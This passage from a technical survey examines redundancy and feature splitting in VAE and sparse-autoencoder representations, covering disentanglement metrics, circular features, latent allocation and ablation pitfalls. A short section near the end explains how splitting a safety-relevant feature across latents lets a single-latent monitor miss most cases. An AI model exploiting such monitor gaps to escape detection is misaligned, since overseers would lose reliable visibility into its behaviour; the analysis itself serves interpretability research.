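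In the middle rows, two half-wheels share 0.69 nats ($\ln 2$), because you can tell from either latent which half the hue is in. Sine and cosine share even more. A large redundant part therefore suggests that latents are copies but doesn't prove it, and joint coordinates count as synergistic only if other factors or noise are mixed into them.

Tokui and Sato turn the decomposition into a score called UniBound. It is the same as MIG except that it subtracts the information in all the other latents combined, rather than in the second-best latent alone, and replaces negative values with zero. They compared the two scores on a constructed code with five slightly noisy latents, one for each of five factors. They then added five latents that each mixed all the factors, so that the added group contained a full copy of the original code but no added latent matched a single factor. As the noise in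 the added latents became negligible, UniBound fell to zero, while MIG kept about 90 per cent of its original value.

They then trained four kinds of VAE with six latents each on 3D Shapes and on dSprites, a similar dataset of black-and-white shapes. One of the four was FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih designed to make latents independent. On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than a β-VAE but a low UniBound, because it stored most factors redundantly across several latents. On 3D Shapes, all four models stored wall hue and object hue redundantly. Hues lie on a circle, so the sine and cosine row is a reason for caution about this result, although three of the models put floor hue mainly in one latent.

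JointVAE was the most redundant model and stored every factor of both datasets redundantly. Yet it was also the only model to encode shape and orientation in single latents. Tokui and Sato attribute this to its one categorical latent (a choice among a few options). Its other latents are continuous.

Their explanation for the redundancy is a training setting. Most VAEs keep the KL term as low as the reconstruction permits, but JointVAE pushes it towards a target, here 40 nats for the continuous latents and 1.1 for the categorical one. Averaged over a dataset, the KL term is the sum of three quantities: the information that the code carries about the picture, the mismatch between each latent's overall distribution and its prior, and the total correlation. The total correlation measures how far the latents are from being independent:

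$$TC(z) = D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of the code over the whole dataset and $q(z_j)$ that of one latent. It is zero only when the latents are independent.

Identifying one of the 480,000 images in 3D Shapes takes $\ln 480{,}000$, or 13.1 nats, so at least 28 nats of a 41.1-nat target can't be information about the image. Tokui and Sato measured a total correlation of 26 nats, so nearly all the excess was dependence between latents. The redundancy fell when they lowered the target. JointVAE's result is therefore evidence about that choice of target more than about categorical latents.

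### Independent latents that share a factor

If excess dependence between latents produces redundancy, removing the dependence should help, which is why FactorVAE and the related β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation. Tokui and Sato prove part of this by showing that the guaranteed amount of redundant information in a latent is never larger than the mutual information between that latent and the others. However, independent latents can still share a factor.

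*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), an early study of more than 12,000 models, found that stronger penalties made the noisy codes $z$ more independent, as intended, but increased the total correlation of their means $\mu$. This matters because the penalty applies to $z$, but researchers usually discard the noise after training and use $\mu$ as the representation. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) set out to explain this finding. The 2018 paper also proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the model and the data.

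Cheng and colleagues show how far the two can diverge with an example of two latents. The means follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For normal distributions, the total correlation is half the logarithm of the product of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries divided by its determinant. Here the second mean is the first divided by ten, so the determinant is $1 \times 0.01 - 0.1^2 = 0$ and the total correlation of the means is infinite.

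Now the encoder adds noise with variance 0.01 to the first latent and 1 to the second. Noise adds to the diagonal only, so the covariance matrix of the noisy code is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its total correlation is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1.0201/1.0101)$, or about 0.005 nats. The second latent has almost switched off, and its faint copy of the first is buried in noise. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed means. As long as the noise levels stay within fixed positive limits, the total correlation of the noisy code has an upper bound, however large that of the means becomes.

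The choice between means and noisy values can therefore determine whether a metric detects a copy. Eastwood and Williams rescale every latent to unit variance before fitting the lasso. Doing this to the means in this example would make the faint copy indistinguishable from the original. MIG on the noisy code would barely register the copy. SAP has a cut-off for latents with very little variation, so its result would depend on where the cut-off was set.

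To remedy this, Cheng and colleagues propose adding a penalty on the encoder's noise. When the noise is small, the noisy code is close to the means, so penalizing the total correlation of one also controls that of the other. In their experiments on dSprites, the noise penalty removed nearly all of the difference.

On 3D Shapes, latents with independent means did not each represent a separate factor. In one of the new models, two latents shared object hue, with $R^2$ values of 0.23 and 0.17, although the correlation between the latents was only 0.017. For orientation, the best latent had an $R^2$ of 0.97 and the next best 0.0001. The SAP score uses the gap between the two highest values for each factor, so orientation contributed 0.97 and object hue only 0.06. Cheng and colleagues use the term "factor disintegration" for cases where several independent latents represent one factor.

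In the fifth row of the hue table, one latent records whether the hue's number is odd or even, and the other records which pair it belongs to. All ten combinations are equally likely, so the latents are exactly independent and their total correlation is zero. Yet both encode the same factor, hue, and neither can identify it alone. Any factor with several values allows recodings like this, and a penalty on total correlation can't detect them because the factors don't appear in its formula.

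The numbers for object hue are weaker evidence than they look. $R^2$ measures how well a straight line fits, and hue is circular, so a low value may partly reflect a curved relationship. For instance, in the hand-written codes of Carbonneau and colleagues, SAP gave sine and cosine a score of 0.6 even though the two play equal roles, because a straight line fits the sine of an angle between 0° and 360° fairly well and the cosine not at all. Mutual information also detects curved relationships, and in one of Cheng and colleagues' models it revealed more shared factors than $R^2$ did.

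The low correlation doesn't prove independence either. Cheng and colleagues make this point about DIP-VAE, a model that penalises correlations directly. In one DIP-VAE, two latents that shared wall hue were almost uncorrelated but clearly dependent, with values arranged in a symmetric pattern around the origin. Sine and cosine are also uncorrelated but dependent, since the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1. For their own model, they base the case for independence on plots of pairs of latents, which look close to independent discrete variables. They also describe each latent as controlling a subset of the hues. That can't be literally true of independent latents if the subsets are disjoint and each latent is constant outside its own, because the value of one latent would then show whether the other was in use. The odd-or-even code illustrates full independence better.

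### Why VAEs switch off some latents and copy others

An ordinary VAE has no separate penalty on total correlation, but its KL term still penalizes copies much more than independent splits. A latent with unit variance over the dataset and a noise level of 0.1 contributes 2.3 nats to the KL term. Two copies with noise levels of 0.14 are about as precise when averaged, but together they contribute 3.9 nats. The odd-or-even code adds no such excess, since the information in its two latents adds up to $\ln 10$, exactly as much as one latent would need.

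The same penalty applies to latents that the data doesn't need. Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, analyse a VAE that also learns the variance $\gamma$ of its decoder's output. As training improves the reconstruction, $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero. Near the optimum, each latent that the VAE keeps at low noise adds roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\gamma)$ to the KL term, or 4.6 nats for $\gamma = 0.0001$. If the pictures vary in $r$ independent directions, keeping fewer than $r$ latents at low noise ruins the reconstruction, while keeping more than $r$ doesn't meaningfully improve it. The best solution therefore keeps exactly $r$ and lets the encoder's noise on the others rise to the level of the prior, so that they add nothing to the KL term.

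This argument concerns only the number of active latents, not which factor each one encodes. It also assumes that the data can be flattened into ordinary $r$-dimensional space without cutting, which excludes factors on a circle. Finally, it describes the optimum, which training may not reach.

In practice, VAEs can switch off too many latents. Yeung, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders*, trained a VAE with 50 latents on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and only 30 stayed active. They saw the same effect in models that still fitted the data poorly, so the inactive latents weren't always superfluous. They trace the problem to early training, when the decoder is still bad at using the latents and switching some off is the quickest way to improve the objective. Latents that have been switched off almost never recover.

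As one remedy, Yeung and colleagues tried dropout, which sets randomly chosen latents to zero during training. With a dropout rate of one half, many more latents stayed active, so dropout would have looked successful if judged by that count alone. But they inferred from blurry reconstructions and blurry new digits, without measuring the redundancy between latents, that the extra latents repeated information already in the code. Dropout encourages this repetition because a factor stored in one latent is missing half the time, whereas a factor copied into three is missing only when all three drop out, one time in eight.

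## Factors that need more than one unit

Completeness, MIG and SAP all give a lower score when a factor is spread over two latents. For some factors, though, one latent isn't enough. Suppose a single latent $f(\theta)$ encodes a hue on a colour circle and changes smoothly with the hue angle $\theta$. The difference between opposite hues is

$$g(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180°).$$

Moving halfway round the circle swaps the two terms, so $g$ changes sign. Because $g$ is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, two opposite hues have the same code. A single latent can avoid this only if its activation jumps at some point on the circle.

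If the ten wall hues of 3D Shapes are numbered from 0 to 9, hues 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle, but their codes are nine steps apart. With the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the distance between two codes depends only on the angle between the hues, so it is 0.62 for any two neighbours and 2 for any two opposite hues. The jump from 9 to 0 also causes errors in practice, because a neural network's encoder is continuous and can't jump. Within a narrow range of hues, its latent has to run back through values that belong to other hues.

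A single latent that encodes an angle has to jump somewhere if the angle goes full circle. Orientation in 3D Shapes runs only from −30 to 30 degrees, so it fits on one latent without a jump.

### The dispute over compactness

One of Ridgeway and Mozer's two arguments against requiring a single latent per factor is that it can make a representation less useful. For example, encoding an orientation as its sine and cosine preserves the similarity between orientations, which a single number can't do. Carbonneau and colleagues extend this argument to complex factors such as facial expression and the phonetic content of speech, which are unlikely to fit in a single dimension.

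A second dimension also makes individual values easier to read out. Ridgeway and Mozer illustrate this with a factor that has four values. If the values lie along a line, one linear cut can separate either end value from the rest, but isolating a middle value takes two. If they lie at the corners of a square, one cut can isolate any of them.

Their other argument, that redundancy makes training less likely to get stuck, is plausible, but their experiments measure other properties and don't test it directly. It also applies only to training, since someone could remove the copies afterwards. The argument from angles is stronger because it applies to the finished representation, but it justifies joint coordinates, not copies.

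*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) still requires one latent to be enough for each factor. In its example, four latents with the values $x$, $x^2$, $y$ and $y^3$ encode rectangles of length $x$ and width $y$. Each latent responds to a single factor, but the code isn't complete, because either of the first two latents is enough to give the length. The code still meets the paper's definition of a disentangled representation, which requires only that one latent can be picked for each factor while keeping nearly all the information.

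The rectangle code passes because $x$ and $y$ are enough by themselves, but sine and cosine fail because neither alone identifies the hue. For ten equally likely hues, the cosine carries 1.75 of the 2.30 nats of information, and the sine 1.61. The rule therefore allows surplus latents but does not allow several latents to encode a factor jointly. Treating sine and cosine as separate factors would satisfy the rule, but hardly anyone thinks of hue as two properties.

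Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and object only that a factor may end up with *unnecessarily* many latents. This objection is compatible with the argument from angles if a factor can need more than one latent. Some of their own examples may be necessary pairs, since the two wall-hue latents in their DIP-VAE behaved much like sine and cosine.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) allows such pairs by defining factors through transformations, such as moving an object to the right. A representation is disentangled if each kind of transformation changes only its own part of the code, which can have several dimensions. In the paper's example, an object moves horizontally and vertically through a grid and changes colour, and all three properties wrap round. A VAE learned one latent for each property but lost the wrap-around. A code with two numbers per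 property preserves it, and each step in a property rotates that property's pair by a fixed angle.

A drawback of this definition is that what counts as one factor depends on how someone groups the transformations. Horizontal and vertical position can be two factors with one latent each, or a single factor, "position", with a two-dimensional part of the representation. But a solid object's rotations about three axes can't be separate factors under this definition, because the result of turning the object about two axes depends on the order of the turns.

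### Quantities that swing both ways

In an SAE, even a quantity represented along a straight line can need two latents, because latent activations can't be negative. A quantity that takes both signs usually gets two latents with opposite decoder directions, one active for positive values and the other for negative values.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found many such pairs among dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. For each pair of latents, the paper multiplies the cosine similarity of their encoder vectors by that of their decoder vectors. A latent's "antipodality score" is its largest product with any other latent. The score is close to 1 if both cosines are close to −1, but also if both are close to 1, as they would be for two copies. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active more than 30 per cent of the time. The pattern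 held in GPT-2 and Gemma, with both TopK and JumpReLU. The paper also reports nearly opposite decoder vectors, which copies would not have.

Dorrell (2026) notes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that these pairs disappear with AbsoluteTopK, an activation rule that keeps the values largest in absolute size, even if they are negative. This is the best evidence that the ban on negative values causes the pairs.

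A single latent could represent the quantity if the decoder's offset moved to the quantity's lowest value and the latent measured the distance from there. For example, if a quantity is −1 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, one latent with the offset at −1 reconstructs it perfectly, but its average activation is 1. With the offset at 0, two opposed latents have a total average activation of 0.5, which halves the L1 penalty.

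Dorrell solves the one-dimensional case in general. When the penalty is small, reconstruction is almost perfect and the total activation is the average distance between the data and the offset, which is smallest when the offset is the median. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is the minimum, so all other values lie above the offset and one latent is enough. One latent is also enough if the quantity is at its maximum more than half the time, but it then measures how far the quantity is below its maximum. Otherwise, the best solution has two opposed latents. Each is active at most half the time, which fits Dorrell's report that the dense latents in Gemma 2 fired on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs.

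A cluster of unusually high values doesn't justify a third latent, because moving activation between latents with the same direction doesn't change the loss. When Dorrell optimised ten non-negative units on a single quantity, only two became active, and their values matched the theory. The result assumes an L1 penalty and a single quantity, so it explains why pairs form but doesn't predict how many a real dictionary will have.

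### Curved features in language models

Circles also appear inside language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activation vectors for days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, as do those for months. Intervening on these circles affected the models' answers to calendar arithmetic problems, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

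A circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model has a circular feature. Suppose the model has twelve separate on-off features, one for each month, and nearby months tend to occur in the same texts. If the covariance between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, shifting every month by one leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so its principal directions are sines and cosines. Compressing the twelve features into the few directions with the most variance can therefore arrange them in a circle, even though each feature is one-dimensional.

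The representation can be read as one circular feature with two coordinates or as twelve separate features, each with its own latent. Interventions show that the model uses the plane of the circle, but this result alone doesn't distinguish the two readings, because moving a point in that plane would also change twelve separate features that lie in it.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters since the last line break along an open curve that bends through several dimensions, and sparse latents each cover a stretch of it.

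A character count doesn't wrap around, so it could lie on a straight line without any jump, but the four-value example suggests why a curve may still be useful. A linear readout along a straight line can be largest only at an end, while on a suitable curve it can be largest at, say, 40 characters. The number of dimensions a factor needs therefore depends on both its shape and what later layers compute from it.

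### How training divides latents between features

Curved features could be a problem for SAEs because latents can divide a curve almost without limit. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows this with points on a circle of radius 1. As the number of latents grew, each covered a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly.

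The slight improvement comes from the L1 penalty, which the extra latents reduce without adding any information about the angle. If each point is an exact combination of the two nearest decoder directions, the average total activation is 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24, and it can never fall below 1.

In a real dictionary, those latents could have represented other features. Michaud and colleagues model this competition. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The loss then separates into one part per feature, and the best SAE minimises

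$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

$p_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is its number of latents, $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss when the feature is present, and $N$ is the dictionary width. The assumptions are strong, and Michaud and colleagues point out that absorption and overlapping features violate them.

If every feature is a simple on-off property, the first latent for a feature removes almost all of its loss and a second doesn't help. The best dictionary of $N$ latents then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and extra latents always go to new features. For a curved feature, the loss may instead fall gradually with the number of latents $n$, for example as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means that it falls slowly.

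Take two curved features with $\beta = 1$, one present on 16 per cent of inputs and the other on 1 per cent, and ten latents to divide between them. The total loss is $0.16/n_1 + 0.01/n_2$. At the best division, one more latent would help both features equally, so

$$\frac{0.16}{n_1^2} = \frac{0.01}{n_2^2},$$

which gives $n_1 = 4n_2$, or eight latents for the common feature and two for the rare one. The loss is 0.025, compared with 0.034 for an equal division. For general $\beta$, the ratio is $16^{1/(1+\beta)}$, so at $\beta = 0.05$ the common feature gets 14 times as many latents.

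The effect on very rare features is larger. Suppose the competing feature is on-off and present once in a million inputs, and a single latent would remove its whole loss. The common curved feature takes about 400 latents when $\beta = 1$, and about 5,200 when $\beta = 0.05$, before giving the next latent to the rare feature would reduce the total loss more.

Michaud and colleagues then consider many features whose frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank from most to least common. If all of them have the loss $n^{-\beta}$, the best allocation is

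$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

When $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, latents keep spreading to new features as the dictionary gets wider, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. When $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents no matter how wide the dictionary gets. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the most common feature takes up about a third of the latents, and making the dictionary ten times wider increases the number of features found only fivefold.

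A single curved feature can cause this. In a simulation where all the other features were on-off and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

### Whether real dictionaries do this

The answer depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, neither of which is known for a real model. $\beta$ depends strongly on the geometry of the feature. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the length of the vectors also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They suggest that the SAE then learns an ordinary set of axes, with two latents pointing in opposite directions along each axis.

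A likely reason is that the ReLU encoder's fixed threshold can't select the same narrow range of angles for inputs of every length. Suppose a latent activates when the component of the input along its direction exceeds 0.9. For vectors of length 1, it activates within 26 degrees of that direction. For vectors of length 2, it activates within 63 degrees, and for vectors of length 0.5 it never activates.

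Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic because a feature can be present more or less intensely, and Engels and colleagues observed this variation in practice. The result for varying lengths is the best evidence that curved features don't occupy most of a real dictionary, though it comes from synthetic shapes.

Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less reliable. They sorted the latents of two SAEs for Google's Gemma models by how often they fired, measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes, and inferred an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ should be about −0.26 and −0.43. A negative $\alpha$ is below any positive $\beta$, which would put these dictionaries in the harmless regime. Even the corrected figures are weak evidence, because splitting and absorption change how often latents fire.

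If many latents divided up a low-dimensional curve, their decoder directions would be crowded together. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, few latents had a very close neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, all of those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, but they might be copies, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

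### Separating needed units from wasteful ones

The examples suggest a way to test whether a factor needs all the units that share it. A researcher removes one unit, lets the others readjust their activations and directions, and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. The decoder's offset has to stay fixed, because otherwise a single unit could replace an opposed pair by firing on almost every input.

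| Group | Effect of removing units | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine in a VAE | Some hues become indistinguishable | Both needed |
| Opposed pair in an SAE | Half of the range disappears | Both needed |
| Two exact copies | None | One is wasteful |
| Two latents that divide a range by strength | None, since one can cover the whole range | One is wasteful |
| 24 latents round a circle | None while three evenly spaced latents remain | 21 are wasteful |

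Three latents are enough for the circle because every point in the plane lies between two directions that are 120 degrees apart.

The test has to use the reconstruction error rather than the full training loss. By the same calculation as before, cutting the 24 latents to three raises the L1 penalty by 64 per cent, so all 24 would look useful under the full loss.

Having a latent for each day of the week is wasteful if the seven vectors lie exactly in one plane, because the latents for Sunday and Tuesday can together reconstruct Monday without a Monday latent. But if Monday also has a component outside the plane, perhaps representing its association with the start of the working week, removing its latent loses that component.

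## Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and what it costs

Most evidence for feature splitting in language models comes from training dictionaries of different widths on the same activations and comparing what their latents respond to. Researchers rely on this comparison because nobody has a list of the factors in a language model, whereas on a synthetic circle they can calculate how many latents a factor needs.

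### Splits that follow meaning

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for what happened when they widened the dictionaries for their one-layer model. The base64 latent mentioned earlier became three when the width rose from 512 to 4,096, and many more at 16,384. One of the three fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digits latent gives much less weight to digits. This makes sense because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another.

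The third latent appears to respond to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Its top examples contained such strings, and the top examples of the other two latents did not. This pattern was not obvious at first, but the latent's strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces written in base64, hinted at it. All three latents follow a real distinction, so this split looks like a refinement.

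Latents for the word "the" split in a similar way. The narrowest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A wider dictionary had separate latents for "the" in machine learning (predicting "dataset" and "classifier"), abstract algebra ("quotient" and "subgroup"), and gravitation and field theory ("gauge" and "Lagrangian"). One run had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

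These refinements don't form a tree, because latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary width to the next. Bricken and colleagues found this by linking latents in different dictionaries whose activations overlapped. We would expect merging if many narrow latents are combinations of broader ones. For example, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text is a special case of both a latent for "the" and one for machine-learning text.

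As a control, researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code. The meaningful subdivisions in the trained model therefore reflect something the model learned, not only patterns in the text. The control also shows that an SAE will split a context even when there is no sensible way to split it.

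In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended this work to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group for earthquakes.

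Even the widest dictionary had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Having eleven latents for San Francisco but none for some boroughs fits the model of Michaud and colleagues, in which features compete for latents. It doesn't prove that the San Francisco latents displaced the boroughs, because a concept's frequency in the text also matters. A concept had a 50 per cent chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive, so that frequency was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens.

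A sparse autoencoder can represent a concept without a dedicated latent for it. In an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### A binary attribute in ten or more pieces

A person can say that a split follows meaning only if they recognise the meaning. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a more objective reference for one narrow task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

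Earlier research had found that the model does this by detecting which name occurs twice and where, ruling that name out, and copying the other one. Three attributes therefore describe a prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and the position (whether the indirect object's name comes first or second).

Makelov and colleagues used these labels to build a supervised dictionary with one unit for each value of each attribute. The unit for a value $v$ is the average activation vector over all prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

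$$u_v = \bar{a}_v - \bar{a}.$$

An activation vector is then approximately $\bar{a}$ plus three units, one per attribute. To change an attribute from $v$ to $v'$, a researcher swaps one unit for another:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_v + u_{v'}.$$

The benchmark for an edit was the model's prediction when given the activations of a prompt that really had the new value. The supervised edits clearly succeeded, matching the benchmark more than 80 per cent of the time, except for some edits to the subject, where the model's prediction mostly matched the benchmark even without an edit.

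They then tried the same edits with two kinds of SAE, one trained on prompts from the task and the other on general web text. To avoid relying on anyone's interpretation of the latents, they used a search algorithm to find which ones to remove and add for each prompt to bring the activation vector closest to the target.

| Dictionary | Latents changed per edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 (one removed, one added) | Precise control |
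| SAE trained on the task | 2, 4 or 6 | Control of position and, to a small extent, of the indirect object |
| SAE trained on general text | Often 32 or more | Needed for any clear effect |

Splitting only partly explains the result in the last row. The large edits often discarded nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed, which amounts to replacing the activation vector. SAEs trained on the task with random, frozen decoder directions did about as well as SAEs trained on general text, so the general-text SAEs were probably poor dictionaries for this task in several ways. Makelov and colleagues also note that they did not tune their SAEs exhaustively.

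The SAEs trained on the task showed the clearest splitting. At the input to one attention head (a component that moves information between words), they divided position among ten or more latents that could have represented other attributes instead. This is the partition described earlier that has no visible theme.

Such a split could have come from overfitting to the particulars of one training run. To test this, Makelov and colleagues retrained the SAE with different random seeds and, separately, with different datasets. In both cases, the position latents matched those of the original run better than expected by chance, so overfitting does not fully explain the split.

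They also reproduced the effect with artificial data made up of two round clouds of points, one for each value of a binary attribute. The natural dictionary has two latents, one per cloud. But for any sparsity penalty and any amount of data, a suitable random dictionary with enough latents achieves a lower training loss, because two latents leave most of the scatter within each cloud unexplained and extra latents can reconstruct some of it.

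Makelov and colleagues caution that the SAE has not necessarily failed, since a binary position attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the model's activations. However, their supervised edits show that a dictionary with one unit per position value can control the model well, so the ten-way split is at least a worse tool for control.

It is harder to say whether the ten pieces mean anything. Similar pieces recurred across runs, so they may follow a distinction that nobody has noticed, as the third base64 latent did. But an SAE can also lower its loss by dividing the two clouds, which have no subtypes.

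### Latents for a direction the model barely uses

A split can also reflect real variation in the activations that has little effect on the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 small with SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers.

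In layer 10, one region of a two-dimensional map of the decoder directions contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and 2 from the output-trained one. Some of the 593 were interpretable individually, but they had no common theme. Their similarity was geometric: they all pointed partly away from the direction in which the activations vary most.

The model hardly uses that direction for most tokens. The direction's large variance comes from extreme values at the first token of each text, with smaller outliers at the markers between documents. For all tokens after the first, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from an unrelated text. This changed the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance.

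An ordinary SAE has to track this component anyway, because any error in it counts towards the squared error. The output-trained SAE reproduced it almost perfectly at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.26).

Each of the ordinary SAE's 593 latents in this region points partly away from the shared direction and can represent something else as well, so calling them all wasted on one direction would be an exaggeration. They also make up only about 2 per cent of the roughly 33,000 live latents in that dictionary.

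In layer 6, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "killed by", "directed by" and "step-by-step", while the output-trained SAE had fewer, broader ones. For predicting words that open a sentence, such as "However" and "Finally", one region of the map had 67 ordinary latents and 3 output-trained ones. A second region of similar latents had 8 and 19, which brings the totals to 75 and 22. The markers between documents had the opposite pattern, with 2 ordinary latents and 48 output-trained ones. Training on the output therefore reduces splitting for some factors and increases it for others.

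### Ablations that understate a feature

Researchers often measure a latent's importance by ablation, which means setting its activation to zero and recording how the output changes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* does this for a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". It measures the change in the difference between the logits of "sad" and "happy", where a logit is the model's score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The latents for wanting to be alone and for sadness have the two largest effects.

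Suppose the sadness latent adds 2 to the difference. If the dictionary had stored sadness as two exact copies, each would add 1, and removing either would lower the difference by only 1. Someone who ablated one latent at a time would conclude that sadness matters half as much as it does. With ten copies, each would have an effect of 0.2, and all of them might be left off the list of important latents. Removing all the copies together would still lower the difference by 2.

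The error is larger when the output saturates. Suppose that "sad" and "happy" are the only possible answers, and that two copies each add 3 to a logit difference that would otherwise be zero:

| Latents removed | Logit difference | Probability of "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 |
| One copy | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both copies | 0 | 0.500 |

Removing one copy lowers the probability by 0.045, while removing both lowers it by 0.498, more than five times the sum of the two separate effects. Measuring logits, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* does, avoids this saturation, but later layers can saturate in the same way.

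The faster alternative to ablation has the same problem with copies. It estimates each latent's effect by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the output to its decoder direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the ablation effects. When two copies split a feature's activation, they also split its estimated effect, so each looks less important than the feature. Adding up the copies' estimates corrects this as long as the model's output changes roughly in proportion to the activation.

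When a feature is partitioned, only one part is active on any input, so ablating that part shows the feature's full effect on that input. Averaged over a dataset, however, ablating a single part understates the feature's effect. If there were ten equally common parts, each would have a tenth of the feature's average effect.

Ablating one copy of a feature may have little effect because the other copies remain, but amplifying one doesn't have this problem. Exact copies share a decoder direction, so adding the same amount along any of them has the same effect. A copied feature can therefore seem sufficient to produce a behaviour but unnecessary for it. Barez and colleagues recommend testing both sufficiency and necessity, and they read a weak ablation effect as a sign that the model can express the concept through redundant latents. A weak effect could also mean that the latent does nothing,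 and ablating the latents together can tell these cases apart.

Ablating latents jointly requires knowing which ones belong together. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups latents that fire together on a handful of prompts about countries and their properties. Removing whole groups changed the model's answers in predictable ways. This method suits copies of a feature, which fire together, but it has no direct way to connect latents that partition a feature, because they fire on different inputs.

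### Monitoring with one latent

Bricken and colleagues propose using SAEs to monitor when a particular latent activates, for example one linked to a safety risk. If the feature is split into ten equally common parts, a monitor on one part will miss 90 per cent of cases, even if it produces no false positives.

Monitoring all ten parts restores the coverage but also combines their false alarms. If each part fires wrongly on one token in 10,000, the combined alarm can be wrong on up to ten in 10,000. Copies are less of a problem because each one fires whenever the feature is present. However, the alarm threshold has to account for how much of the activation the copy carries. If a copy carries half, a threshold of 1 would miss every case where the feature's full strength is below 2.

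Common checks on latents are poor at revealing when a latent fails to fire on its concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* measured specificity for several Claude 3 Sonnet latents by having another model grade about 1,000 activations of each for whether the concept was present. Sensitivity, meaning how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present, was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. Splitting reduces sensitivity but can leave specificity perfect, so a specificity check can fail to detect it.

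One of the team's latents responds to errors in computer code, including misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs. It works in Python, C and Scheme, and it doesn't fire on spelling mistakes in English prose. But the team suspects that many other latents represent other kinds of code errors, so it's unclear how many errors an alarm based on this latent alone would catch. Absorption can also leave gaps in a latent that appears to cover a whole concept.

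### Counting latents

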